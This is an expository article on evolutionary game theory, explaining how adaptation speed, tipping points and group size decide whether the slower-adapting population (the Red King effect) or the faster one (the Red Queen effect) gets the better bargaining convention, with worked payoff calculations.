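# When the faster-adapting population wins: reversals of the Red King effect in bargaining between populations

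## Two populations that learn to bargain at different speeds

When two groups deal with each other repeatedly, they usually settle into a regular way of dividing the gains, and one group may take the larger share every time. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through populations when the more successful ones leave more offspring or attract more imitators. It shows that, surprisingly, the group that adapts more slowly sometimes gets the larger share, which biologists call the Red King effect. When the group that adapts faster gets the larger share, they call it the Red Queen effect. They developed both ideas for pairs of species, but the same mathematics can describe buyers and sellers, a majority and a minority, or AI agents and the people they deal with. In the last case, one side may well adapt much faster than the other.

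Ants and the caterpillars of lycaenid butterflies are a standard example of bargaining between populations. The ants guard the caterpillars against parasites that would otherwise kill many of them, and the caterpillars spend much of their energy on secretions rich in sugar and protein, which the ants eat. Both species do better with this arrangement than without it, but the ants would benefit from more food for less guarding, and the caterpillars from the reverse. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studied the problem with the mathematical methods described below, explained in a University of Washington announcement how the terms evolve. Every time some ants evolve to leave in search of something better, caterpillars that offer more food gain an advantage. If the ants stay, they eventually evolve to accept less. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how long each population can refuse poor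 terms before its behaviour changes.

### The game

*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) reduces this kind of bargaining to a game with two strategies for each population. Claiming means holding out for the larger share, and conceding means accepting the smaller one. (Much of the literature calls these strategies Selfish and Generous, or Hawk and Dove.) Population 1 claims by playing A and concedes by playing B, while population 2 claims by playing D and concedes by playing C. Each cell of the table gives population 1's payoff and then population 2's.

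| | Population 2 concedes (C) | Population 2 claims (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Population 1 claims (A)** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Population 1 concedes (B)** | k, k | 1, 2 |

If one side claims and the other concedes, they agree, and the claimer gets 2 while the conceder gets 1. If both claim, they don't agree and both get nothing. If both concede, each gets k, where 0 ≤ k < 2.

The two agreements, (A,C) and (B,D), are the conventions of this game, meaning that nobody gains by departing from them alone. Suppose everyone in population 1 claims and everyone in population 2 concedes. A member of population 1 who switched to conceding would get k instead of 2, and a member of population 2 who switched to claiming would get 0 instead of 1. As long as k is below 2, claiming beats conceding against a partner who concedes, so mutual conceding cannot last, even if it seems fair.

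The parameter k is the payoff each side gets when both concede. When k is below 1, both sides prefer even their less favored convention to mutual concession. Veller and colleagues regard this as the most interesting case, because the two populations agree that some convention is better than none and disagree only about which. When k is above 1, a member of the losing side would be better off if both sides conceded. At k = 1.5, mutual concession yields the same total payoff as a convention, 3, split evenly. It is still unstable, because each side can raise its own payoff from 1.5 to 2 by claiming.

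### How the mix of strategies changes

At any moment some members of a population claim and others concede. Let x be the share of population 1 that claims and y the share of population 2 that claims, and suppose that members of the two populations meet at random. A claimer in population 1 gets 2 from each conceder it meets and nothing from each claimer, while a conceder gets k from conceders and 1 from claimers. Their average payoffs are

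πA = 2(1 − y)

πB = k(1 − y) + y

and the average over the whole of population 1 is π̄₁ = x·πA + (1 − x)·πB. Population 2's payoffs have the same form with x in place of y: πD = 2(1 − x) for claiming and πC = k(1 − x) + x for conceding.

Replicator dynamics is a rule for how the mix then changes. A strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds its population's average:

dx/dt = m · x · (πA − π̄₁)

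dy/dt = n · y · (πD − π̄₂)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the shares of claimers change. The bracket gives the direction, with claimers becoming more common when claiming has a higher payoff than the average and less common when it has a lower one. The equations include the factor x because strategies spread from the individuals who already use them, through offspring or imitation. A strategy that hardly anyone uses therefore spreads slowly at first, and one that nobody uses never appears. The constants m and n set the pace of each population. If m is one eighth of n, population 1 is the slow side and changes one eighth as fast as population 2 in response to the same difference in payoff.

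Putting the formula for the average into the first equation turns it into

dx/dt = m · x(1 − x) · (πA − πB).

Population 1 therefore moves toward whichever strategy has the higher payoff, which depends only on y. Likewise, population 2's direction depends only on the mix of strategies in population 1. The rates m and n do not change these directions or which conventions exist. They can only affect which convention the two populations reach from a given starting point.

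The model assumes that populations are infinitely large and that nobody experiments with a strategy at random, so chance plays no part. It also does not explain why one population is slower. Veller and colleagues object that m and n have no clear biological interpretation, since a population might be slow because its generations are long or because differences in payoff have little influence on who reproduces. These two causes have different consequences when populations are finite.

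### Why the populations end in a convention

Claiming gives a high payoff when most of the other population concedes and a low one when most of it claims. The tipping point is the share of conceders in one population at which claiming and conceding give members of the other population the same payoff. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) calculate in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that this share is two thirds for k = 1.5. If more than two thirds of population 2 concede, members of population 1 do better by claiming, and if fewer do, they do better by conceding.

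Suppose that population 2 is above its tipping level of conceders and population 1 is below its own. Population 1 then has reason to claim more and population 2 has reason to concede more. Each change strengthens the other until the populations reach (A,C). If the roles are reversed, they reach (B,D). In the remaining cases, either both populations contain many claimers and have reason to concede, or both contain many conceders and have reason to claim. Both move in the same direction until one crosses its tipping level. This reverses the other population's incentive, and the two then move in opposite directions to (A,C) or (B,D).

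There is also a rest point where both populations sit exactly at the tipping point, but it is unstable, so the slightest push moves them toward one convention or the other. The possible starting mixes form a square, with x along one side and y along the other, and the only mixes that lead to this rest point lie on a single curve that divides the square in two. Mixes on one side of the curve lead to (A,C) and those on the other side lead to (B,D), and these two regions are the conventions' basins of attraction. When the populations adapt at the same rate, the basins are mirror images and each covers half of the square. When the rates differ, the curve bends, and one basin grows while the other shrinks.

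### The Red Queen and the Red King

Until 2003 most biologists would have guessed that the faster population gets the larger basin. That guess comes from research on species that are enemies. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain patterns of extinction in the fossil record. He named it after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country one has to run as fast as one can just to stay in place. *Should we hail the Red King?*, a study of the genomes of lichen-forming fungi, recounts that he later extended the idea to competition between species in general. The Red Queen then became the usual name for evolutionary arms races.

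Veller and colleagues model an arms race as a game in which one population's gain is the other's loss. Population 1 gets 1 and population 2 gets 0 when the play is (A,C) or (B,D), and the payoffs are reversed in the other two cases. If population 1 plays A and population 2 plays C, a mutant in population 2 that plays D does better and takes over. Population 1 then does better with B, after which population 2 does better with C, and so on without end. Hosts and parasites are the familiar example, with hosts evolving immunity and parasites evolving ways around it. The two populations never settle into a convention, and the one that responds faster has the advantage more of the time.

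Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, asked whether the same holds for species that benefit each other. Earlier work had mostly asked how such cooperation survives. They studied how the partners come to divide the benefit, using replicator equations with a separate rate for each species. They found that the slowly evolving species is likely to get a disproportionate share, but in their model this holds only when k is above 1. When k is below 1, the fast species has the larger basin of attraction. The payoffs in their best-known example correspond to k = 1.5, so it favours the slow species.

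A numerical case shows how adapting slowly can benefit a population. Suppose that k = 1.5, population 2 adapts eight times as fast as population 1, and half of each population claims. Claiming then has an average payoff of 1 and conceding 1.25, so both populations begin to concede more. When the share of claimers in population 2 has fallen from a half to a third, the share in population 1, according to the equations, has fallen only from 50 to about 49 per cent. Two thirds of population 2 now concede, which is the tipping point beyond which claiming gives population 1 the higher payoff. Population 1 turns back toward claiming while population 2 continues to concede more, and they end up in the convention that the slower population prefers.

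In a book chapter of the same year, with the same main title, Bergstrom and Lachmann argue that slow evolution keeps a species from changing its behavior quickly and so lets it commit to threats. Economists have similarly found that a negotiator who cannot make concessions may get a better deal than one who can. The "threat" here is only that the slow side's claimers will keep claiming for some time, even though claiming currently gives them a low payoff. The name "Red King" comes from a story about chess, told in the University of Washington's announcement. The Red King and the Red Queen stand on opposite sides of the board and have to agree on a place to meet. The King points out that he can move only one square at a time, so the Queen, who can cross the board in one move, gives in and comes to him.

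The story fits only half of the cases, though. If the same two populations start with a fifth of each claiming, claiming yields 1.6 and conceding 1.4, so both sides begin to claim more. When the fast side's share of claimers reaches a third, the slow side's has risen only from 20 to about 21 per cent, and the slow side has reason to concede from then on. Adapting slowly therefore helps when both sides are under pressure to concede, but hurts when both are moving towards claiming the larger share. *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003), a Max Planck Society press release on the work, likewise reports that the slow side gains from starts in which most pairs are selfish on both sides, and the fast side from starts in which most are generous on both sides.

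So the overall result depends on how many starting mixes there are of each kind, which depends on where the tipping point lies. With equal rates, each basin takes up half of the square. Gokhale and Traulsen repeat the calculation with k = 1.5 for a species that evolves at one eighth of its partner's rate, and most starting mixes now lead to the slower species' preferred convention. Solving the equations gives a figure of about 60 per cent, so the faster species still wins from about 40 per cent of starting mixes despite the large difference in speed.

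### What it means to win

A population can "win" in these models in two senses. In the short run, the winner is the population whose preferred convention has the larger basin of attraction. In the long run, chance moves finite populations back and forth between conventions many times, and the winner is the population whose preferred convention prevails for more of the time. Veller and colleagues find that the short-run and long-run winners often differ. In either case, the losing population still gets 1 in every encounter, which is more than it would get if both sides claimed.

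A convention whose basin covers 60 per cent of the square arises 60 per cent of the time only if all starting mixes are equally likely. Nobody has shown that real populations start that way, and Bergstrom and Lachmann had a reason to think they would not. Each species grows best in places where it claims and its partner concedes. Most individuals of both species will therefore come from places where their own kind mostly claims, so when they meet, pairs of claimers will be unusually common. Those starts favour the slow side, so on this argument population structure adds to its advantage. But if the members of each population have learned to concede among themselves, and both populations therefore begin by mostly conceding, the fast side wins even at k = 1.5.

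## How the tipping point decides whether speed helps or hurts

In the game above, Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the slow side has the larger basin when k is above 1 and the fast side has it when k is below 1. This happens because k sets the tipping point, which determines how many starting mixes push both sides towards conceding and how many push both towards claiming.

### Where the tipping point lies

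Let c be the share of the other population that concedes. A claimer then gets 2c on average, and a conceder gets kc from conceders plus 1 − c from claimers. At the tipping point the two are equal:

2c = kc + 1 − c

c = 1/(3 − k)

This value of c is usually written x\*. It is a share of conceders, whereas x in the previous section's equations was a share of claimers. The formula gives 2/3 at k = 1.5, 1/2 at k = 1, and 0.4 at k = 0.5. As k approaches 2, x\* approaches 1, because claiming against a conceder then gains almost nothing over conceding and is worthwhile only if hardly anyone on the other side claims.

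The formula is easier to carry over to other games if one splits it into a gain and a risk. The gain is what a player adds to its payoff by claiming against a conceder, which is 2 − k here. The risk is what it loses by claiming against another claimer, which is 1, since it gets 0 where conceding would have brought 1. Then

x\* = risk / (risk + gain).

The tipping point is above one half when the risk is larger than the gain, and below one half when the gain is larger.

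The snowdrift game, which Gokhale and Traulsen use, shows how this works with different payoffs. Two drivers are stuck in the snow, and getting home is worth b to each. Clearing the road costs c in total (c is now a cost, not the share of conceders), and the drivers split it if both shovel. Staying in the car is claiming and shovelling is conceding. Against a driver who shovels, the gain from claiming is c/2, the half of the cost it saves. Against one who stays in the car, the risk is b − c, the payoff that claiming forfeits. The tipping point is 2(b − c)/(2b − c). With b = 2 and c = 1 it is 2/3, and the payoffs are those of the game with k = 1.5. If c rises to 1.6, the tipping point falls to 1/3. It passes one half when the cost is two thirds of the benefit, so the game can favour either the slower or the faster side, depending on the ratio of cost to benefit.

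These formulas do not contain the rates of adaptation m and n. The model in *From friend to foe and back* has a different structure but the same property. In it, hosts and their partners can evolve from helping each other to exploiting each other and back. Changing how fast one side evolves relative to the other leaves the resting points where they are but moves the boundary between the starting points that lead to mutual benefit and those that lead to exploitation.

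### Why one half is the dividing line

Let p be the share of the slow side that concedes and q the share of the fast side that concedes. The lines p = x\* and q = x\* divide the square of starting mixes into four rectangles.

| Starting mix | Area | Who gets the better convention |
|---|---|---|
| Slow side below x\*, fast side above | x\*(1 − x\*) | Slow side |
| Slow side above x\*, fast side below | x\*(1 − x\*) | Fast side |
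| Both sides below x\* | x\*² | Mostly the slow side |
| Both sides above x\* | (1 − x\*)² | Mostly the fast side |

In the top two rows, the incentives already point towards a convention, and speed makes no difference. These two rectangles always have the same area, so they cancel out.

In the other two rectangles, the fast side usually reaches x\* first. This hurts the fast side when both sides are conceding more and helps it when both are claiming more, as in the numerical cases in the previous section.

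Gokhale and Traulsen argue that the overall result depends on which of these two rectangles is larger. At k = 1.5 their areas are 4/9 and 1/9, so there are four times as many starting points where adapting faster leads to conceding as where it leads to claiming. At k = 0.5 the areas are 0.16 and 0.36, and the faster population has the advantage. At k = 1 the areas are equal, and the populations' speeds don't affect the size of the basins.

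The argument holds only if both populations have the same tipping point. If their payoffs differ, the shape of the boundary matters as well as the size of the rectangles. Gokhale and Traulsen move x\* without changing k, by enlarging the groups that interact.

Veller and colleagues provide a check on the rule in populations small enough for chance to matter. They computed the outcome after 50 generations from every possible starting mix. In separate comparisons, they slowed one population by making its generations ten times as long, by cutting the influence of payoff differences on who reproduced to a tenth, or by giving it 25 members against the other side's 250. At k = 0.5 the fast side did better in all three comparisons, though only slightly when the difference lay in generation time. At k = 1.5 the slow side did better in all three. A tenfold difference in mutation rate had no visible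 effect at either value. These results agree with the rule on which side benefits, but they are short-run and cover only two values of k, so they do not locate the exact point where the advantage switches.

### When the fast side adjusts at once

The rule becomes simple if one side is so fast that it adjusts completely before the other starts to move. The following calculation is arithmetic on the payoffs, not a published result.

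The fast side's behavior depends only on p, the share of the slow side that concedes. If p is above x\*, claiming gives the fast side more, so all of it claims. Against claimers, members of the slow side get 1 from conceding and nothing from claiming, so the slow side concedes more and more. This raises p further above x\*, and the fast side keeps claiming. If p is below x\*, the whole fast side concedes. The slow side then gets 2 from claiming and only k from conceding, so it claims more and p falls further.

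The fast side therefore wins whenever the share of conceders on the slow side starts above x\*, whatever the fast side's own starting mix. If all starting mixes are equally likely, the fast side wins with probability 1 − x\*. The table of rectangles gives the same result, because x\*(1 − x\*) + (1 − x\*)² = 1 − x\*.

Real differences in speed are finite, and the replicator equations give the boundary between the basins for any ratio of speeds. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and what remains can be integrated exactly. Define the distance of a mix p from the tipping point as

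D(p) = x\* ln(x\*/p) + (1 − x\*) ln((1 − x\*)/(1 − p)).

This is zero at p = x\* and grows as the mix moves away from it in either direction, without limit as the population approaches all claimers or all conceders. When both populations start on the same side of x\*, the boundary is the set of mixes for which

D(p)/m = D(q)/n.

On the boundary, each side's distance from the tipping point divided by its speed is the same. If this ratio is smaller for the fast side, that side reaches the tipping point first. With equal speeds, the boundary is the diagonal p = q. As the fast side speeds up, the boundary rotates towards the line p = x\*, and it reaches that line when the fast side adjusts instantly.

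Computing the areas on each side of the boundary gives the fast side's share of starting mixes:

| k | x\* | Fast side adapts 8 times as fast | Fast side adjusts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 56% | 60% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 60% | 67% |

An eightfold difference in speed already produces about 60 per cent of the largest effect speed can have. Increasing the difference to a thousandfold would add at most 7 percentage points in any row. For any k between 0 and 1.5, speed can't give either side more than two thirds of the starts, so a more lopsided outcome requires a more extreme tipping point.

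The case of instant adaptation requires the fast side to start with at least a few claimers and a few conceders, because a strategy that nobody uses cannot spread under replicator dynamics.

### Two demands over ten units

The rule is easier to see in a game with a sum to divide than with the abstract payoffs 2, 1 and k. In a Nash demand game, two parties each demand a share of, say, 10 units. If the demands total 10 or less, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise there is no agreement. Here each party chooses between a low demand L and a high demand H = 10 − L, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

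Someone who demands L gets L from everybody, because L fits with either demand. Someone who demands H gets it only from partners who demand L. If a share c of the partners concedes, demanding H yields cH on average, and the two demands are equally good when cH = L. The tipping point is therefore

x\* = L/H.

When L = 10/3 and H = 20/3, the high demand is twice the low one, the tipping point is one half, and the game is the earlier one with k = 1 in different units. The slow side has the advantage if the low demand is more than 10/3, and the fast side has it if the low demand is less. The table shows average payoffs after the populations have settled, assuming the fast side adjusts instantly and the starting points are evenly spread.

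| Demands | x\* | Fast side wins | Fast side's average payoff | Slow side's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 0.67 | 33% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.43 | 57% | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.25 | 75% | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.11 | 89% | 8.1 | 1.9 |

The less a conceder gets, the less a claimer has to lose. With demands of 1 and 9, a claimer gives up a guaranteed 1 for a chance at 9, which is the better choice on average if more than one partner in nine concedes. From almost any starting point, both populations therefore move towards claiming, and the faster one gets there first.

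In this game the slow side's advantage is also much smaller than the fast side's can be. The slow side wins most often when the demands are nearly equal, so it gains little by winning. Its average lead over the fast side peaks at about 0.7 units out of 10, when the demands are roughly 4.2 and 5.8. The fast side's average lead is 3 units with demands of 2 and 8, and more than 6 with demands of 1 and 9. The Red King effect in this game is therefore limited to conventions that are already close to fair, and the very unequal ones go mostly to the fast side.

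Each side here has only two possible demands and nothing to fall back on. A fallback would change the ratio L/H, and a third demand of 5 would make an equal split possible, so the figures are not a forecast for bargaining in which people have a fallback or can demand 5.

### Moving first

Economists call a game sequential when one side, the first mover, chooses before the other responds. Suppose the game with payoffs 2, 1 and k is played this way, and the first mover knows that the other side will reply in its own interest. The first mover gets 2 if it claims, because the other side's best reply is to concede, and 1 if it concedes, because the best reply is then to claim. It therefore claims and gets its preferred convention, whatever the value of k.

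A slow population facing a very fast one also moves first, in a sense, but its move is just its starting mix of claimers and conceders, which nobody chose with the fast side's response in mind. If k = 0.5 and half of the slow side claims, the fast side responds by claiming, and the slow side loses. The slow side would have won if 70 per cent of its members had claimed, but no single member gains by helping to bring that about. The fast side responds to the population average, so a claimer in the slow population meets the same partners as a conceder.

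In many symbioses, each host has its own population of symbionts, as each person has their own gut bacteria, and the symbionts evolve much faster than the host. Damore and Gore (2011), in *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions*, built this structure into a game-theoretic model. They found that if the symbionts evolve fast enough, the populations end up distributed as they would be in a sequential game in which the host moves first. They report that the result holds when the parameters change and extends to games with a continuous range of strategies and to games with more than two players.

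In the example with k = 0.5, changing the structure so that each host's symbionts adapt to that host alone reverses the outcome, even with the same payoffs and half of the hosts claiming at the start. The symbionts of a claiming host learn to concede, and the host gets 2. The symbionts of a conceding host learn to claim, and the host gets 1. Claiming hosts therefore leave more offspring, and claiming spreads through the slow population until the slow side has the convention it prefers. The value of k doesn't matter, because once the symbionts have adapted, the two sides never both concede.

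The rule about x\* and one half depends on random mixing between the populations. If fast partners adapt to the individual they are dealing with, that individual benefits from its own stubbornness, and slowness helps in all of these bargaining games. If they adapt to the slow population as a whole, the benefit of one member's stubbornness is shared by that whole population, and slowness helps only when x\* is above one half. Many relationships probably fall in between.

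Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, reached a similar conclusion about a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each party does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In their analysis of two species, the fast-adapting one became highly cooperative and the slow one gave little in return. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has no tipping point, so their result is not evidence for the rule about one half. It does suggest that a fast population can lose out to a slow one in other kinds of games.

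Moving second is better when a player benefits from countering the other's choice, as in the arms-race game from the previous section. If population 1 has to choose first, population 2 answers A with D and B with C and wins every time. Damore and Gore accordingly find that the slow host is at a disadvantage in antagonistic relationships, such as those with parasites. A host population with equal numbers of both types would be hard to exploit if parasites could only adapt to the average host, but it gets no such protection when each host's own parasites adapt to that host.

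Dividing a fixed sum differs from an arms race because both parties lose if they fail to agree, even though any agreement that gives one party more gives the other less. If both demand 6 out of 10, both get nothing, so each has a reason to give way to a partner that has visibly stopped changing its demand. An arms race has no such shared loss, so a party that stops adapting only makes itself easier to beat.

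### When starts are not evenly spread

Every percentage so far assumes that all starting mixes are equally likely, and the results are sensitive to this. In the game with demands of 4 and 6, the tipping point is two thirds, so under this assumption the slow side wins two thirds of the time against a partner that adjusts at once. But suppose 80 per cent of the slow side concedes at the start. Demanding 6 then earns the fast side 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 on average, compared with 4 for conceding, so the fast side demands 6 and wins. If only 50 per cent of the slow side concedes, with the same payoffs and speeds, demanding 6 earns 3 on average, so the fast side concedes and loses.

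If the fast side is only eight times as fast, its own starting mix also matters a little. Against a slow side that starts with 80 per cent conceders, it wins unless about 95 per cent or more of its own members start out conceding. Against a slow side that starts with 50 per cent conceders, it loses unless fewer than about 22 per cent of its own members start out conceding. Below that level, it wins because it has so few conceders that the slow side reaches the tipping point first.

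With demands of 1 and 9, the tipping point is one ninth, and the fast side wins from both of these starting points. To win, the slow side would need more than eight ninths of its members to demand 9 at the outset, even though that demand usually brings nothing if the other side makes it too.

With instant adjustment, the fast side's chance of winning is the chance that the slow side starts with more than x\* conceders. This holds for any assumption about how the slow side starts, not only the even spread. If between 40 and 60 per cent of the slow side always concedes at first, the slow side wins every time with demands of 4 and 6, and the fast side wins every time with demands of 1 and 9. A moderate starting mix thus turns the tendency described by the rule into a certainty. But a lopsided mix can overturn the rule. If the slow side is used to giving way, and at least 70 per cent of it always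 concedes at first, the fast side wins every time even with demands of 4 and 6.

The comparison between x\* and one half is therefore a good guide when nothing is known about how the slow side will begin, or when it begins near an even mix. If the share of its members that concede at the start is known, it is better to compare x\* with that share. Near the tipping point, small differences in the share have large effects. With demands of 4 and 6 and an instantly adjusting partner, a slow population ends up with 6 in every encounter if 65 per cent of its members concede at the start, but with 4 if 68 per cent do.

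## Bargaining in groups of more than two

In every game so far, one member of each population meets one member of the other. Many real encounters are larger. For example, several ants usually attend one caterpillar, which may be safe as long as some of them stand guard. Gokhale and Traulsen extended the snowdrift game to such groups and found that group size alone can shift the advantage from the slower-adapting population to the faster-adapting one.

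### When one concession is enough

In their game, a player meets d − 1 random members of the other population. If at least one of the d players concedes, every player receives a benefit b, and the conceders split a total cost c equally. With j conceders, each conceder gets b − c/j and each claimer gets b. If nobody concedes, nobody gets anything. The game between two drivers in the snow is the case d = 2, and with b = 2 and c = 1 its payoffs are those of the earlier game with k = 1.5.

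Both conventions still exist in larger groups. When everyone in one population claims and everyone in the other concedes, a conceder meets only claimers, so it bears the whole cost and gets b − c, while a claimer gets b. With b = 2 and c = 1, these payoffs are 1 and 2 for any group size. Group size matters because it moves the tipping point.

Let x be the share of the other population that concedes. A claimer gets the benefit unless all d − 1 of its partners claim too, so its average payoff is

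b[1 − (1 − x)^(d − 1)].

A conceder always gets the benefit but pays a share of the cost, which depends on how many partners happen to concede as well. Averaging over all possible groups gives it

b − c[1 − (1 − x)^d] / (dx).

The tipping point x\* is the value of x at which these are equal, which means that

b(1 − x)^(d − 1) = c[1 − (1 − x)^d] / (dx).

The left side is the gain from conceding. A player's concession affects the benefit only if none of its partners concedes, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(d − 1). The right side is the player's expected share of the cost. In a larger group this share is smaller because more players split the cost, but the chance that nobody else concedes shrinks much faster.

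Suppose that half of the other population concedes, with b = 2 and c = 1. In a group of two, conceding gains 1 on average and costs 0.75, so it is worthwhile. It is not worthwhile in a group of three, where it gains 0.5 and costs 0.58, or in a group of five, where it gains 0.125 and costs 0.39. Claiming is safer in larger groups because someone else is more likely to do the work.

This happens even though the payoff from mutual concession rises with group size. If all players concede, each gets 1.5 in a group of two, 1.8 in a group of five and 1.95 in a group of twenty. In the two-player game, raising this payoff raised the tipping point and helped the slower-adapting population. As the group grows, however, the tipping point falls, because a claimer in a large group usually faces at least one conceder.

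### The reversal at three players

For three players with b = 2 and c = 1, the condition reduces to 5x² − 9x + 3 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.44. The rectangle argument still applies when both populations have the same tipping point, and since 0.44 is below one half, the advantage passes to the fast side as soon as a third player joins. The table gives the tipping point for several group sizes and the share of starting mixes from which the fast side wins. These shares come from integrating the replicator equations, as for pairs.

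| Players in the group | x\* | Fast side adapts 8 times as fast | Fast side adjusts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 40% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 55% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 68% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.063 | 90% | 94% |

Gokhale and Traulsen simulated a twenty-player game as well as a two-player one. When both species adapt at the same rate, half of the starting mixes still lead to each convention. When one species adapts at an eighth of the other's rate, most starting mixes lead to the fast species' preferred convention, the reverse of their result for pairs. An interactive version of the model that Gokhale published in 2013 has the same reversal with five players.

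In groups of twenty with an eightfold difference in speed, the fast side averages about 1.9 per encounter and the slow side about 1.1. In pairs, the slow side leads by a smaller margin, 1.6 to 1.4. If the fast side in a group of twenty adjusts at once, the slow side wins only if at least about 94 per cent of its members start out claiming.

The tipping point is roughly inversely proportional to group size because the number of conceders a player expects to meet at that point changes little. This number is about 0.9 among two partners, 1.0 among four and 1.2 among nineteen. Claiming becomes the better choice once a player expects about one conceder among its partners, and in a group of twenty that requires only a small share of the population to concede.

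That the reversal comes at three players depends on the cost being half the benefit. Setting x = 1/2 in the condition for the tipping point gives the ratio at which speed stops mattering:

c/b = d / (2^d − 1).

The slow side has the advantage if the ratio of the cost of conceding to the benefit is below a threshold, and the fast side has it if the ratio is above. The threshold is 2/3 for pairs, 3/7 for groups of three, about 0.16 for groups of five and below 0.01 for groups of ten. So a concession with a very low cost can preserve the slow side's advantage in small groups, but hardly in large ones.

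### Unequal numbers of partners

Gokhale and Traulsen point out that an ant deals with only one caterpillar, so for the ant this is a two-player game, while the caterpillar deals with many ants at once. They therefore gave each population its own group size and studied the simplest unequal case. Each member of the fast population plays a three-player game with two members of the slow one, while each member of the slow population plays a two-player game with one member of the fast one.

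There are now two tipping points. Members of the fast side do better by claiming once 44 per cent of the slow side concedes, while members of the slow side need 67 per cent of the fast side to concede. The slow side loses the advantage it had in pairs. When the equations are solved for an eightfold difference in speed, about 61 per cent of the starting mixes lead to the outcome that favours the fast side, compared with 40 per cent in pairs.

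The rule about one half cannot predict this, because it relies on two of the four rectangles in the square cancelling out. Here they don't:

| Starting mix | Share of starts | Who gets the better convention |
|---|---|---|
| Slow side below 44% conceders, fast side above 67% | 15% | Slow side |
| Slow side above 44% conceders, fast side below 67% | 37% | Fast side |
| Slow side below 44% conceders, fast side below 67% | 29% | Mostly the slow side |
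| Slow side above 44% conceders, fast side above 67% | 19% | Mostly the fast side |

The rule would predict a win for the slow side because it compares only the last two rows. It leaves out the fast side's lead of 22 percentage points in the first two rows, where the incentives already point to a convention and speed makes no difference. The curve that separates the basins in the last two rows has also changed shape, since the two populations now respond to different payoffs. An exact result requires solving the equations for this case.

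The same calculation separates the effect of speed from the effect of partner numbers. If both populations adapted at the same rate, the population whose members have two partners each would win from about 65 per cent of starting mixes. This falls to 61 per cent if that population adapts eight times as fast, and to 56 per cent if it adjusts instantly. The faster population wins more often than the slower one, which makes this a Red Queen effect by the usual definition. However, it wins because its members have more partners to rely on, and its speed reduces that advantage.

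Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, explored unequal numbers more widely. They used the same payoffs, with b = 2 and c = 1, and let a number of individuals from each species meet, each playing against every member of the other species in the encounter. When the two species adapt at the same speed, the one with fewer participants gets the larger share. This agrees with the case above, since each member of the smaller party has more partners and can more safely rely on them to concede.

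They then made one species evolve eight times slower than the other, fixed the number of fast participants at eight and varied the number of slow ones. With one slow host and eight fast symbionts, the host has the larger basin of attraction. With four hosts, the symbionts have the larger basin. They describe this as one-to-many contact producing the Red King effect and many-to-many contact producing the Red Queen effect.

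If the fast side adjusts instantly, the result depends only on how many slow partners each fast individual has. As with pairs, the fast side wins whenever the slow side's share of conceders is above the fast side's tipping point. A symbiont with one host plays a two-player game with a tipping point of 0.67, so the symbionts win from a third of all starting mixes. With four hosts, it plays a five-player game with a tipping point of 0.26, and the share rises to 74 per cent. The number of symbionts per host affects the outcome only when the difference in speed is finite, because the hosts' incentives then also matter while the symbionts are still adjusting.

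Here too, the name of the effect can mislead about its cause, because speed helps the eight symbionts of a single host. They would win from roughly a sixth of the starting mixes if they adapted at the host's rate, and from a third if they adapted instantly. The host does well because it has eight partners, while each symbiont has only one. With four hosts, the hosts would have the advantage at equal speeds because they are fewer than the symbionts, but the symbionts' speed reverses that advantage.

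Damore and Gore also found that the slow partner benefits when one host has many symbionts, but through a different mechanism. In their model, symbionts adapt to the host they live with, so those living with a host that claims adapt by conceding. In the model of Gao and colleagues, symbionts adapt to the average host, and the host's advantage comes from the number of its partners. Both mechanisms could act together in nature.

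Gao and colleagues suggest that differences of this kind might explain why the faster species appears to dominate in some natural partnerships and the slower one in others. Their example of the faster species dominating is the fungi that live inside grasses and seem to reduce their hosts' sexual reproduction. Lichens and the partnerships between invertebrates and algae are among their examples of the slower species dominating. This is a conjecture, because they did not compare the model with measured participant numbers, payoffs or rates of adaptation in any of these cases.

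### More than two species

A group can also contain members of several species, each adapting at its own rate. Shibasaki (2019), in *The evolutionary game of interspecific mutualism in the multi-species model*, studied communities of two or more species in which every species interacts with all the others. Conditions for stable outcomes can be derived for any number of species. The model can be used to predict whether faster evolution is an advantage for the relatively fast species, but this is difficult for the relatively slow ones, because what happens to them depends on what has already happened to the fast ones.

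A small example, separate from Shibasaki's model, illustrates this dependence. Suppose three species each send one member to a three-player snowdrift game with b = 2 and c = 1. One species adjusts immediately, another more slowly, and the third most slowly. At the start, half the members of the slowest species concede.

If fewer than 37.5 per cent of the middle species concede at the start, the fastest species does better by conceding. The other two species can then claim, and each gets 2. If more than 37.5 per cent concede, the fastest species claims instead, and the other two play the two-player game, in which the tipping point is two thirds. Only half of the slowest species concedes, so the middle species does better by conceding and ends up with 1.

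Raising the middle species' starting share of conceders from 35 to 40 per cent halves its final payoff, because it changes how the fastest species responds. Knowing only that the middle species adapts faster than one partner and slower than the other is not enough to predict the outcome.

### How far the group results carry

The calculations above assume infinitely large populations that mix at random, so each group is a fresh random draw and a player can expect the same share of conceders among its partners as in the whole population. In a population of 25, the smallest that Veller and colleagues simulated, a group of twenty would include most of the other side, and the formula for the tipping point would no longer be accurate. If the same individuals met repeatedly, they could also respond to each other's past behavior, which players in these models cannot do.

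Gokhale and Traulsen, like Gao and colleagues, leave out interactions within a species. This matters most when one individual deals with many. With one host and eight symbionts, the model calculates each symbiont's payoff as if it were alone with the host, so a symbiont that concedes to a claiming host bears the full burden. In a real encounter, the other seven might share that burden or leave it to one of them. Either would change the symbionts' tipping point and therefore the number of starting mixes from which they win.

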